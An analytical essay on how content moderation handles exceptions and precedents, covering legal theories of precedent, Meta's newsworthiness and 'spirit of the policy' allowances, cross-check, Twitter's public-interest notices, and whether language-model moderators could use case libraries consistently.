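# Precedents for exceptions in content moderation, and whether they can guide AI moderators

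## Rules, exceptions and precedents in content moderation

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform keeps up, restricts or takes down. Large platforms have written rules for this, but they sometimes leave up a post that breaks the rules because it is news or otherwise of public interest. Some companies explain these exceptions and some do not, and it is often unclear whether an exception made in March has any bearing on a similar post in June. This question became more pressing in 2026, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, handed much of its review to language models.

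Suppose a news agency posts a video of a gunman shooting a politician at a rally. The wound is visible, and the platform's rules forbid footage of violent death. The moderator could take the video down, as the rule requires. But the rule may allow violent footage shared to condemn the violence, and the agency's caption may or may not be enough for the video to qualify. Less severe options than removal are a warning screen, an age limit, or blocking the video only in countries where it is illegal. The moderator might also conclude that the video breaks the rule and that no clause permits it, but that the public should see it anyway. At a company like Meta, an ordinary moderator cannot make that decision and has to escalate the post.

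Two days later, a private account posts the same shooting from another angle, with no caption. Someone now has to decide whether the earlier decision should affect this one.

### From the written rule to the appeal

Platforms start with a written rule, then have to apply it to more speech than any staff could read. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Feerst cites 500 million tweets and more than 700,000 hours of new YouTube video a day, figures from the early 2020s. Software therefore normally checks posts first. A classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) estimates how likely it is that a post breaks a rule, and the company picks a threshold above which the software acts alone. Feerst's example is a ban on nipples with an exception for breastfeeding, which the software applies through a second threshold: it blocks an image if it is more than 95 percent confident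 that there is a nipple and more than 80 percent confident that there is no baby.

Detecting a post and deciding whether to remove it are separate tasks, though companies' statistics can blur them. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress that AI took down more than 95 percent of the hate speech the company removed and identified 98 or 99 percent of the terrorist content. Feerst interprets the hate speech figure as describing software that both judges and removes posts, and the terrorism figure as describing software that mostly finds material for people to judge.

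Platforms also use a matching bank alongside the classifier. The bank stores content that the company has already judged. Software compares each new upload with the bank and treats copies, including slightly altered ones, the same way as the original. This lets a platform find thousands of re-uploads of a mass shooting video. Matching is a crude form of precedent, since the old decision settles the new case and nobody looks at the caption. If the first decision was wrong, the software repeats the error on each copy it finds.

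Posts that the software cannot settle go to a reviewer, who until recently was nearly always a person and may now be a language model. The reviewer applies the rule and any exceptions written into it. Harder posts are escalated to specialist staff, who may be allowed to make exceptions that reviewers are not. Finally, the user can appeal, asking the company or an outside body for a fresh decision. Feerst suspects that so many laws in this area require appeals because people are uneasy about machines judging speech with no way to reach a human.

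In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), the legal scholar Tim Wu described this arrangement as a hybrid in which machines handle routine cases and leave the hard ones to people. He expected people to keep deciding hard cases for the foreseeable future, because software that simply follows rules produces absurd results where the rules are unclear or contradict each other. The AI successes he had in mind were in chess and quiz shows. A language model can read a policy and argue about its purpose, so Wu's division of work between machines and people needs a better defence now than it did in 2019.

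### Two ways of leaving the video up

The clause about condemning violence is a written exception. It is part of the rule, and any reviewer can apply it. An allowance is a decision to leave the video up even though it breaks the rule and the exception doesn't cover it. The best-known kind is Meta's newsworthiness allowance, and its best-known case is the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War.

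Legal philosophers draw much the same distinction but use the word "exception" more strictly. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, considers a sign reading "Do not enter unless authorized personnel". She treats the "unless" clause, a written exception, as part of the rule and so, strictly speaking, not an exception. A doctor who runs past the sign to treat a heart attack relies on an allowance that stands outside the rule, and Finkelstein calls only this kind of allowance an exception.

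A company might want both written exceptions and allowances because they suit different cases. A written exception is easy to apply and users can read it in advance, but someone has to think of it beforehand. An allowance can deal with a post that nobody foresaw, but it requires discretion, which most companies would not want to give to thousands of reviewers. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) uses search warrants to show why discretion might be limited. American courts have thrown out evidence because the police searched 2124 8th Street with a warrant for 2144. Such strictness keeps police officers from deciding for themselves which building a warrant really means, even if it looks pedantic. Restricting allowances to escalation follows the same logic. The reviewer who removes the news video may be making a bad decision even though the division of powers is sensible.

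Frederick Schauer, the American legal philosopher who wrote that book, had discussed exceptions directly in his article "Exceptions" (1991). As Finkelstein reports the argument, an exception prevails when a decision-maker sees that applying the rule would not serve its purpose. There is then "no difference between adding an exception to a rule and simply changing it". On this view, an exception often shows only that the rule was worded too broadly for its purpose. If a ban on gore keeps catching human rights groups that document massacres, the company should redraft the ban instead of granting exceptions. Schauer would still have judges depart from a rule's wording only where following it would be absurd, because a rule that gives way whenever it fails its purpose has no force of its own.

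Finkelstein objects that this leaves no real exceptions, since each one becomes either part of the rule or a new rule. Self-defence is the kind of example she has in mind. It permits some killings, yet it can be a separate provision that applies to many offences, not just murder. The news video seems to support her objection. The ban on gore exists to spare viewers distress, and the video would distress them as much as footage of any other killing, so the rule fits its purpose. The reason to keep the video up is a different value, the public's need to know what happened. That value can also conflict with the rules on nudity or hate speech, so redrafting one rule will not resolve every such conflict.

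Schauer still has a strong practical point. Leaving up the agency's video in effect changes what the platform permits, and other news agencies will reasonably want to know whether the change applies to them.

### What a precedent is

A precedent is a past decision that counts as a reason to decide a relevantly similar case the same way. The developed form of this idea comes from the courts of common law countries such as England and the United States. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a judgment there typically has five parts: the facts, the legal question in dispute, the reasoning, the ruling that answers the question, and the result for the parties. Later courts must take account of the ruling (*ratio decidendi*), but side remarks (*obiter dicta*) are not binding. Most cases set no precedent, because the parties agree about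 the law and dispute only what happened. Most moderation decisions would set none either. For example, finding that the blood in a clip is stage make-up settles only a fact about that clip. A moderation precedent would have to answer a question that will come up again, such as whether a news agency may show a politician's death.

Hardisty's *Reflections On Stare Decisis* notes that courts sort precedents into two classes, binding and persuasive. A later court must follow a binding precedent where it applies, but need only weigh a persuasive one. Higher courts' decisions have authority over lower courts, and a court's earlier decisions have authority over its later ones. This second kind of authority is called *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by what has been decided. A platform could have either kind of authority or both. The escalation team's decisions might bind every reviewer below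 it, and they might also bind the team itself a year later, when half its members have left.

It is often hard to tell how broadly a ruling applies. In a British case of 1932, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposed snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. That ruling could cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure if its maker is careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the judgment must be read as a whole, since the reasoning tends to support one level of generality over another. Moderators who record only "left up, newsworthy" leave their successors no reasoning to consult. The earlier decision covers the second video of the shooting, from the private account, if the ruling was that anyone may document a political killing, but not if it was only about news agencies.

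Even when a precedent appears to apply, a later court may distinguish it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. The new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one and add at least one more, and it must still support the result in the old case. Suppose the first ruling was that a video stays up if it shows a killing, the victim was a public figure and a news outlet posted it. A later moderator may remove a video that meets all three conditions if its caption also praises the gunman, because the first video had no such praise. But the moderator may not remove it for showing the wound, because the first video also showed the wound and stayed up. Legal theorists have built a formal model of precedent from constraints like these.

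Overruling goes further and removes the earlier decision's force as precedent. Courts that can overrule themselves usually need a stronger reason than believing the earlier decision was wrong, and many require it to be "clearly" or "plainly" wrong.

### Following a decision and learning from it

Schauer's best-known claim about precedent, made in "Precedent" (1987) and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, is that much of what people call following precedent is only learning from the past. If he boils an egg for six minutes and likes the result, he boils the next one for six minutes because he has learned that this is the right time, not because his earlier choice binds him. A judge who finds a decision from another state convincing and rules the same way is also learning from it. She follows precedent only if the past decision is itself part of her reason, and would still be a reason to rule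 the same way if she thought it mistaken.

Many people find it odd to follow a past decision just because it was made, and Schauer quotes some of them. Jeremy Bentham thought it amounted to acting without reason, and Oliver Wendell Holmes called it "revolting" that a rule should persist because someone laid it down in the time of Henry IV. Defenders argue that people can plan around a settled answer even when it is imperfect, and that no court could function if every past decision were open in every case. Both arguments apply to platforms. A newsroom would like to know before uploading footage whether it will be removed, and a moderation department cannot debate the purpose of the violence rule several thousand times a day. But the second argument weakens as machine review gets cheaper, because a language model can reopen the same question repeatedly without tiring.

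Schauer also proposed testing the influence of precedent by counting how often it alone made a judge decide a case differently than she otherwise would have. From the available evidence, he concluded that precedent influenced the Supreme Court only rarely and weakly. Edmundson (2007) quotes and amends this test in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, arguing that a norm can operate without changing the outcome. Precedent and policy often support the same decision, and sometimes a judge has no prior view and can follow the precedent instead of forming one.

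Researchers can easily test whether a precedent changes a language model's decision by giving the model the same case with and without the precedent. The test is nearly impossible to run on judges, because nobody can see what the same judge would have done without the precedent.

### Giving a model the policy, the cases or both

Older classifiers learned their standard from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy could mean relabelling and retraining. A language model can instead take the policy as text when it makes each decision. In this practice, called policy-as-prompt, the company puts the rule in the model's prompt, or input text, together with the post and a question. The company can change the rule by editing the text, but the answers can also shift with the wording in ways nobody intended.

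Past cases can also go into the prompt. A program turns each decided post in a case library into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a new post arrives, the program finds the stored posts with the closest embeddings and adds them, with their outcomes, to the prompt. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This measure only approximates legal similarity. Two captions about the same shooting may have close embeddings even though one mourns the victim and the other cheers the shooting. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), a method for both people and models, therefore adds a second step in which the decision-maker marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that does not apply.

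Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tried to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the cases. They tested two systems, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of text. Each system judged posts with the written rules, with retrieved cases (usually the five most similar), with both, or with neither. Some posts were Reddit comments subject to their own community's rules, and any cases retrieved for them had to come from the same community. Others came under Facebook's hate speech policy, divided into 41 categories.

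If a system may choose only among the rules that appear in the retrieved cases, its score can rise merely because it has fewer answers to choose from. To avoid this, the main comparison kept the list of possible answers fixed and added the cases to the full policy. With the cases added, Jev generally got better at naming the exact rule. Laya's results were less consistent. The cases often changed how many posts it flagged without making it any better at telling violations from harmless posts.

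A system can score better without following precedent in Schauer's sense. Mazzoni and Failla cite earlier research in which examples helped language models even when some of the labels were wrong, because the examples also showed the format and the range of possible answers. A more direct test would be to reverse the recorded outcomes and see whether the system's decisions reverse too. One could also choose precedents that the model would decide the other way on its own, and count how often it follows them.

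### Consistency, contestability and auditability

These three properties are what precedent ought to improve, and a system can have one without the others.

Consistency means that posts alike in the relevant respects get the same outcome, but it is hard to say which respects are relevant. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, argues that any two cases are alike in some ways and unlike in others, so decision-makers ascribe likeness rather than discover it. An evaluator therefore has to choose in advance which features matter (who posted, what the caption says, whether the victim is identifiable) and then measure how often pairs that match on those features receive the same decision. It also helps to check that decisions stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes, such as the name of the account, and that they change when a relevant one does. Without the second check, a platform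 that removes everything would get a perfect score. Agreement with human labels is a weaker guide than it looks. Feerst warns that if fifty people cannot agree on whether a post breaks the rule, automation will only reach the same disputed results faster.

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can learn the reasons for it, dispute them and have the decision changed. Measures of contestability include how many users receive a reason specific to their post (including any past case the decision relied on), how many can appeal, how long appeals take and how often they succeed. A low success rate may mean that first decisions are good or that reviewers never change their minds. Having people who do not know the first outcome judge a sample of rejected appeals again would help to distinguish these explanations. It also matters whether a successful appeal corrects the case library or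 the matching bank, or only restores the post.

A moderation system is auditable if outsiders can check from its records which exceptions the company made, why, and whether it treated similar cases alike. Chen and Zhang argue that writing down the exact cases behind a judgment makes its reasoning easier to audit. A company can measure auditability by giving an outsider a random sample of records and finding the share of decisions whose reasons the outsider can work out. The sample has to include refusals, because a list of the newsworthy videos that a platform left up doesn't show whether it took down equally newsworthy ones. Auditors also need to check whether the cited cases influenced the decision. Edmundson reports that some political scientists who study the Supreme Court think the justices mostly cite precedent to justify conclusions they had already reached. A language model that lists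 three past cases under its decision may be doing the same. An auditor with access to the model can test this by removing the three cases, running the post again and seeing whether the decision changes.

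## Meta's newsworthiness allowance

Under its newsworthiness allowance, Meta leaves up a post that breaks its rules if it judges that the public interest in seeing the post outweighs the risk of harm. The allowance dates from October 2016 and can override any of the Community Standards, Meta's published content rules.

### The "Napalm Girl" photograph

In September 2016 a Norwegian writer, Tom Egeland, posted "The Terror of War" on Facebook. The Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph shows nine-year-old Kim Phúc running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook (the company took the name Meta in 2021) removed it as nudity, along with other people's copies. Fortune (2016) reported that the company also deleted a post in which Norway's prime minister protested against the censorship.

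In Facebook's first defence, a spokesman accepted that the image was iconic but said it was "difficult to create a distinction" between this photograph of a naked child and others, according to Fortune (2016). The company worried that an exception would set a precedent that committed it to more, because it could not say how this picture differed.

Facebook gave in later the same day. In a post explaining the reversal, it said that the photograph's global and historical importance outweighed the importance of keeping nudity off the site. It also admitted that there was often "no clear line" between images that have such importance and images that don't. It therefore restored "this particular photo" wherever people had shared it, without trying to draw that line. The ruling was about as narrow as possible, and it gave a photographer with a different picture of a naked child in a war almost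 nothing to rely on.

The reviewers who took the picture down were doing their job, since Facebook trained its front-line staff to follow a thick rulebook with as little discretion as possible, Fortune (2016) reported. If a removal drew more complaints, regional managers looked at it again, and if the controversy continued, it could reach top executives in the United States. A post's chance of reaching someone with the power to make an exception therefore depended partly on how much people complained about it. After the Norwegian dispute, a Facebook manager said that the company had improved its escalation process so that controversial images would surface sooner, according to Fortune's *Facebook Will Remove Fewer Pictures in Wake of Vietnam Photo Flap* (2016).

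In October, Kaplan and Osofsky (2016) announced the general allowance in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, writing that Facebook would begin allowing more items that people found newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if they broke the rules. The two executives gave no criteria. They called newsworthiness "highly subjective" and said the company would work out the details with its partners.

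Meta traces the allowance to the photograph, but the company was already making exceptions for a politician. Fortune (2016) summarised a Wall Street Journal report, published on the day of the announcement, that Mark Zuckerberg had overruled staff who wanted to delete posts by Donald Trump's campaign as hate speech. The Washington Post later traced the practice to a 2015 video in which Trump called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. According to Business Standard's account of the Post story, senior leaders including Zuckerberg wanted to remove the video, but the company instead allowed posts like it as political discourse.

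### Politicians' speech, 2019 to 2021

In slides from a July 2019 meeting, *Product Policy Forum* (2019), Facebook's policy staff listed "potential for inconsistent outcomes" as the drawback of their existing approach of weighing each case separately. That approach had produced five allowances for politicians so far that year. The staff considered keeping it, permitting everything politicians said regardless of the rules, or presuming that politicians' posts were newsworthy unless the risk of harm outweighed the public interest. They recommended the presumption, while noting that people might see it as a privilege for the powerful.

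None of these options involved recording past decisions and following them, as a court normally would to deal with inconsistent judgments. The presumption made outcomes more predictable, but only by favouring one group of speakers.

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran Facebook's global affairs, made the policy public in September 2019. In *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* (2019), he said the company would treat politicians' speech as newsworthy content that people should, as a general rule, see and hear. The presumption did not cover paid advertisements or speech that endangered people. Clegg argued that voters in an open democracy should judge politicians for themselves, and that a private company should not referee what politicians said. In June 2020 Zuckerberg added that Facebook would label posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy,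 according to Axios' *Facebook to label newsworthy posts that otherwise break its rules* (2020).

The policy came under scrutiny after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. During the riot, Trump posted a video in which he asked the rioters to go home and told them "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video and a later post for praising people engaged in violence. It blocked him from posting for 24 hours and the next day made the suspension indefinite. It then referred the case to the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its content decisions. Facebook must follow the Board's rulings on individual cases but only has to respond to its policy recommendations.

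In May 2021, the Oversight Board's decision *Former President Trump's suspension* upheld Facebook's suspension of Trump but not its indefinite length, which had no basis in Facebook's published rules. Facebook told the Board that it had never applied the newsworthiness allowance to anything on Trump's Facebook page or Instagram account.

Facebook could also leave a post up by deciding that it broke no rule. The company told the Board that reviewers or software had marked 20 of Trump's posts as violations before it decided that they were not. Webb (2021) points out in *Facebook still has a double standard for politicians* that Trump's remark about protests against police brutality, "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", stayed up because Facebook held that it did not break the rule on inciting violence. A generous reading of a rule has the same effect as an allowance, but nobody records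 it as one, so an audit of every allowance Facebook had ever granted would have found nothing about Trump.

The Oversight Board complained that the public knew little about the allowance or about cross-check, Facebook's extra layer of review for prominent accounts. It thought this secrecy fed the suspicion that politics or money influenced decisions. The Board asked Facebook to explain the process and criteria, and how they applied to political leaders. It also set a priority that later decision-makers could use, which is that preventing harm comes before newsworthiness when an influential user may be about to cause significant harm.

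Facebook dropped the presumption in June. Clegg's *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years* (2021) said that the company would apply the same balancing test to politicians' posts as to everyone else's, and would begin "publishing the rare instances when we apply it".

Critics doubted that the change would matter much. Fortune (2021) objected that the same test still favours politicians because their speech is more newsworthy than an ordinary user's. Webb noted that Facebook could still consider whether a post came from a politician when judging its newsworthiness. Meta's current wording confirms that the speaker "may factor into the balancing test", although nobody's speech is newsworthy by default.

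### The balancing test

Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* sets out the current test. The test would apply to the news agency's video of a politician's shooting if the video broke the rule on graphic violence and no written exception covered it.

Meta first considers the public interest by looking at whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or voices a view that is currently part of a political debate. The shooting video fits neither description well once the police have caught the gunman, though almost everyone would agree that it is news. The July 2019 slides also listed content relating to government misconduct, which the current text does not mention.

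Meta also considers whether the country is at war or holding an election, whether the speech concerns governance or politics, and how the country's political system works, including whether it has a free press. An election and a political victim would probably help the agency's case.

The effect of a free press is less clear. Clegg's 2019 speech suggests that it favours leaving posts up, because journalists will scrutinise what politicians say. But in a country without a free press, the video may be the only record of the shooting, which is an even better reason to keep it. Meta does not say whether a free press counts for or against keeping a post, so two reviewers could agree that a country has no free press and draw opposite conclusions. For a precedent to be useful, a later reviewer has to know which features counted for keeping the post and which counted for removing it.

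Meta weighs the public interest against the risk of physical, emotional or financial harm and any direct threat to public safety. It says it looks to international human rights standards when doing so. Its published examples show that it weighs both sides in practice, but its stated policy, taken literally, would rule out any balancing. Meta says that it removes even newsworthy content when leaving it up "presents a risk of harm", and almost any video of a killing could distress somebody. It has not said how much public interest it takes to outweigh a given harm.

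If the video stays up, Meta can put a warning screen over it and restrict it to adults. These measures also change the balance between public interest and harm, because a warning screen lowers the risk that somebody sees a death without wanting to.

Meta also decides whether an allowance is narrow, covering a single piece of content, or scaled, applying more broadly, for instance to a phrase that many people are using. The restoration of "The Terror of War" worked like a scaled allowance, since it covered every copy. A scaled allowance for the agency could also cover the second video of the shooting, the one from a private account. If the agency's allowance was narrow, someone has to decide the second video separately, and Meta does not say whether that person should consult the first decision.

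### Who may apply it

Reviewers escalate posts that may qualify for the allowance, and Meta's Content Policy team decides whether to grant it. In 2019 the team also took advice from the company's local public policy and communications staff, whose work includes dealing with governments and the press. In 2021 the Oversight Board recommended that the specialists who assess influential users' political speech be free of political and economic interference.

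Meta does not describe any way for users to request an allowance. Whether a post gets one depends on a reviewer noticing that it might qualify, so Meta can treat two identical posts differently if only one reaches the right team. The Oversight Board found that Meta may be applying the allowance at random.

Meta can apply the allowance after it has already removed a post, as it did with a video from Sudan. The video showed a victim of violence after the military coup of October 2021, and Meta took it down under its rule on graphic content. On further review, the company restored it under the allowance with a warning screen and referred the case to the Board. Meta called the removal an error in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Graphic Video* (2022). But the video needed the allowance only because it broke the rule, so whoever removed it seems to have applied the rule correctly. The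 mistake, if there was one, was the failure to escalate it. Meta should record failures to escalate separately from misapplications of the rule, because retraining reviewers on the graphic content rule would not prevent failures to escalate.

### The "spirit of the policy" allowance

Meta also has a "spirit of the policy" allowance for posts that break the wording of a rule without defeating its purpose. Each Community Standard opens with a rationale and then lists what people may not post. Meta can use the allowance to leave up a post when the list requires removal but the rationale and the company's values support keeping it.

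The Oversight Board considered one such decision in 2023. A user had asked for donations of medicines for Sri Lanka during its financial crisis. Meta's rules on pharmaceutical drugs did not permit such requests, but Meta left the post up. The Board agreed with the result but objected that Meta had not told users the allowance existed.

Exceptions based on the spirit of a policy are the kind Schauer had in mind, while the newsworthiness allowance fits Finkelstein's view better. So if Meta keeps invoking the spirit of one policy, it should probably redraft that policy, but repeated newsworthiness decisions don't necessarily mean the rule is flawed.

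Some posts could fall under either exception. In 2016 Facebook weighed the importance of the Vietnam photograph against its own aim of keeping nudity off the site. It could also have argued that a ban on pictures of naked children exists to protect children from exploitation, and that a famous photograph of a bombing or the aftermath of a war crime does not exploit them in that way. This argument would have helped other war photographers more than the first.

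### The yearly figures

On the Board's recommendation, Meta has published since 2022 how many allowances it documents each year, from June 1 to June 1. The shares below are calculated from these counts.

| Year | Allowances | For politicians | Politicians' share | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68 | 13 | 19% | not given |
| 2022–23 | 69 | 9 | 13% | 17 |
| 2023–24 | 32 | 14 | 44% | 6 |
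| 2024–25 | 44 | 20 | 45% | 6 |

These numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter. One scaled allowance can cover many posts, so more posts benefit than there are allowances, but Meta does not say how many more.

Politicians' share of allowances rose from about a fifth to nearly half, partly because everyone else's allowances fell from 60 in 2022–23 to 18 the next year, then rose only to 24 the year after. Over the same period, politicians' allowances more than doubled, from 9 to 20. Before Facebook adopted the presumption, it had granted politicians five allowances by late July 2019, or roughly nine a year. Meta now grants them about twice that many a year, again without a presumption.

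This is what Fortune and Webb would have predicted, but it does not prove that Meta favours politicians. Politicians may have broken the rules more often in 2024, a year with many elections. Meta may also have rewritten some rules so that news outlets no longer needed an allowance. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many posts from each group the Content Policy team considered and how many it turned down.

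As of September 23, 2026, Meta had not added a count of newsworthiness allowances for 2025–26 to its page on newsworthy content. It published the earlier counts each August, and in 2025 it also announced the total in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The March 2026 report has no count either, and Meta's introduction to its *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) does not mention the allowance among the reports it lists. Meta moved from quarterly to twice-yearly reporting in 2026, so the count may just be late. If Meta has stopped publishing it, outsiders will lose this information in the same year that language models took over much of the review.

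### The published examples as precedents

Clegg had promised to publish the instances, but Meta mostly publishes a count of them. It counted 213 allowances over the four years and described only four decisions. Suppose a new member of the Content Policy team had only these four decisions to learn from.

One case concerns a video of alleged police brutality during protests in Colombia, which several media outlets shared. Someone in the background says a slur, which breaks the hate speech rule. Meta left the video up because its public interest value outweighed the harm from hearing the slur incidentally, and added a warning screen and an age limit because the footage was graphic. The new reviewer can infer that an incidental slur is not enough reason to remove footage of possible police abuse. The ruling is sensible and should apply in other countries too. But Meta mentions that media outlets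 shared the video without saying whether this mattered, so a protester who uploads the same footage can't be sure of the same treatment.

The Ukrainian example is harder to use because Meta's one-clause explanation leaves the scope of the exception unclear. The country's defence ministry posted a video that very briefly shows an unidentified charred body, and Meta allowed it, again with a warning screen and an age limit, because it documented an armed conflict. That reason alone would cover most war footage, but the exception would be much narrower if it also mattered that the shot was brief, that nobody could identify the body or that a government posted the video.

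The third case was a post by a federal deputy in Brazil about a fire in a historic cinema. The post criticised the government for neglecting the building and underfunding film, and included a clip from the film *Xica da Silva* in which female nipples are visible. Meta cited both the artistic value of the work and the political criticism. It is therefore unclear whether a film critic would get an allowance for posting the clip without criticising the government, or whether the deputy would get one for a clip with no artistic merit. A cautious reviewer would use the decision to support an allowance only where both reasons are present.

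The Armenian case comes closest to a proper precedent. A video showed uniformed men beating and mocking prisoners of war, and its caption identified the attackers as Azerbaijani soldiers. Meta normally removes content that reveals prisoners' identities, because exposure can put them in danger. It found no evidence that anyone was using such videos to mistreat the detainees further, and similar material was available elsewhere, so it judged that the safety risk was not high. The video also drew attention to possible violations of humanitarian law and could help hold the perpetrators to account, so Meta allowed it with a warning screen. The Oversight Board upheld the decision.

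Because Meta gave reasons on both sides, a later reviewer can tell how a new case differs from this one. If captors were using such videos to punish prisoners, the main reason for thinking the risk low would no longer apply. The effect of a video being available elsewhere is less clear. If a video were the only record of the abuse, publishing it would expose the prisoners more but would also matter more to a prosecutor.

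Three of the four examples involve evidence of war or of possible abuse by police or soldiers, but Meta's list of public interest considerations doesn't include documenting such things. A reviewer would have to study the examples to learn that this kind of evidence matters.

Meta does not date any of the four decisions or say whether they were narrow or scaled. It does not refer to one when explaining another, or say that its staff must consult them. A user whose post is removed cannot find out whether the Content Policy team considered an allowance, so the user cannot argue that the Colombian or Armenian decision should have covered the post.

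The most serious gap is that Meta publishes no refusals. In all four examples the post stayed up, so a reviewer who left everything up would be consistent with them. Refusals would show where the limits are. If Meta had refused to allow a longer video from the same Ukrainian ministry showing the dead man's face, the new reviewer would learn that the first video's short length or the man's anonymity had mattered, and a brief explanation would make clear which.

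## Exceptions decided without published reasons: cross-check, Twitter and YouTube

Meta published brief explanations of four of its newsworthiness allowances. Outsiders know less about cross-check, which helps determine whose posts reach the staff who can grant an allowance, because Meta does not disclose which accounts are on its lists. Twitter publicly labeled the posts it exempted, but even in the best-known case it gave its reasons in only a couple of sentences. YouTube explained its reasons more fully, in training material for its moderators.

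### Cross-check at Meta

Meta began the system now called cross-check in 2013 to avoid mistakenly removing posts from important accounts. If software or a reviewer flags a post from an account on the cross-check lists, Meta leaves the post up while more people review it. Until September 2020, most employees could add to the lists. In October 2021, the lists held about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The company updated that page in November 2024 without giving a newer figure.

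In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Meta documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* recounts that the Journal described a system that exempted Meta's most influential users from normal moderation. Some of Meta's staff thought the practice "not publicly defensible". Exempted users could avoid any penalty by editing or deleting an offending post within 24 hours. The Journal also reported that the footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The video stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta told the Board that it would normally have disabled the account but had only removed the content. It blamed the delay on a backlog.

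After the Journal's report, the Board called on Meta to be open about cross-check, and later that month Meta asked the Board for an opinion on the system. The Board accepted the request in October 2021, having concluded that Facebook's staff had not been "fully forthcoming" with it. It sent Meta 74 questions, and Meta answered 58 fully and 11 in part. The Board published its opinion in December 2022.

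A flagged post from a listed account goes first to a regional team that knows the language and the country. If that team thinks the post breaks a rule, it passes the post to the Early Response Team, the first group with the power to remove it. This team can also apply the newsworthiness and "spirit of the policy" allowances, though it relies on the regional team for translations and context. It may bring in policy, communications and legal staff, and a few cases reach Meta's senior leaders. If reviewers at any stage find the post harmless, the process ends, so wrongful clearances add up across the stages. If the regional team and the Early Response Team each wrongly cleared one in ten of the violating posts they reviewed, nearly a fifth of the violating posts would stay up.

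The post stayed visible to everyone during review, so the listed account in effect received a temporary exception that nobody had decided to grant. Meta aimed to finish the regional review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the possible violation. A final decision took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for users in the United States and 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta acknowledged that people mostly view a post soon after it is published, so a violating post could reach most of its audience before anyone removed it.

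In 2021 Meta added a second route, General Secondary Review, which is open to any user. An algorithm ranks flagged posts by how likely the flag is to be a mistake, how many people the post may reach and how sensitive the topic and the account are. Reviewers get to as many of these posts as they can after they finish with the listed accounts. In 2022 they found 70 to 80 percent of the posts they reviewed to be harmless. If nobody reaches a post within two to four days, Meta carries out the original decision, which may be to remove it. The shortage of reviewers that kept listed accounts' posts up therefore also led Meta to remove other people's posts. The posts that nobody reached were probably harmless less often, because the algorithm puts likely mistakes near the front, but the Board still thought that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number.

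Suppose the news agency that filmed the politician's shooting is on a cross-check list and the private account is not. The agency's video stays up unless a team that could call it newsworthy decides to remove it. The private account's video may be removed before any such team sees it, since only about one in 10,000 posts that Meta marked for enforcement reached those reviewers through cross-check. The agency's footage gets better treatment without anyone at Meta having to decide that it deserves it, so no one has to give a reason.

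When deciding which businesses to list, Meta considered how much they spent on advertising and the seniority of the executives who would have to deal with a mistaken removal. The United States and Canada had 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42 percent of the content that Meta reviewed through the lists. Meta had a dedicated team for enrolling government officials, but no comprehensive way to find the journalists and human rights defenders it mentioned when defending the system. The Board repeatedly asked to see the list, and almost five months later it received limited data without names. A quarter of the Instagram accounts in that data had no stated country and belonged to neither of the two categories that Meta disclosed. Meta also did not show that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

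Meta also had automatic exceptions, which it called "technical corrections". Each one stopped Meta from enforcing a particular rule against a particular account, and Meta applied about a thousand a day. The company admitted that different teams had sometimes added corrections for the same account until it was exempt from a wide range of penalties. An auditor who examined each correction separately could have found nothing wrong and missed their combined effect.

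Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, declined five and said it was still assessing one. It promised to clear the backlog, audit most of the lists every year and publish how many accounts had technical corrections. It also said it would separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons where it could. But it refused to mark listed accounts publicly, let users apply to be listed or report how many views violating posts gained during the delay. Users can now ask Meta to leave them off the lists, though it will not tell them whether they were ever on one. According to a mirrored copy of Meta's report for the first half of 2025, the cross-check teams asked the Board that March how to cover more users. Meta then invested more in a different system, in which several reviewers judge the same post and the majority decides.

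### Twitter's public-interest notice

In June 2019 Twitter admitted that it had let some rule-breaking tweets stand in the public interest without making clear when or how it decided. From then on, it would mark each exception with a notice that readers had to click through to see the tweet, and its algorithms would not promote the tweet.

The Slovak help page of X (formerly Twitter) still has an older version of the policy. Under that version, a tweet could qualify for an exception only if it came from a verified account with more than 100,000 followers that belonged to an office-holder, a candidate or nominee for office, or a registered party. The Trust and Safety team made a recommendation and consulted colleagues with backgrounds in fields such as human rights, journalism and law. Senior managers then weighed the likely harm against the public interest.

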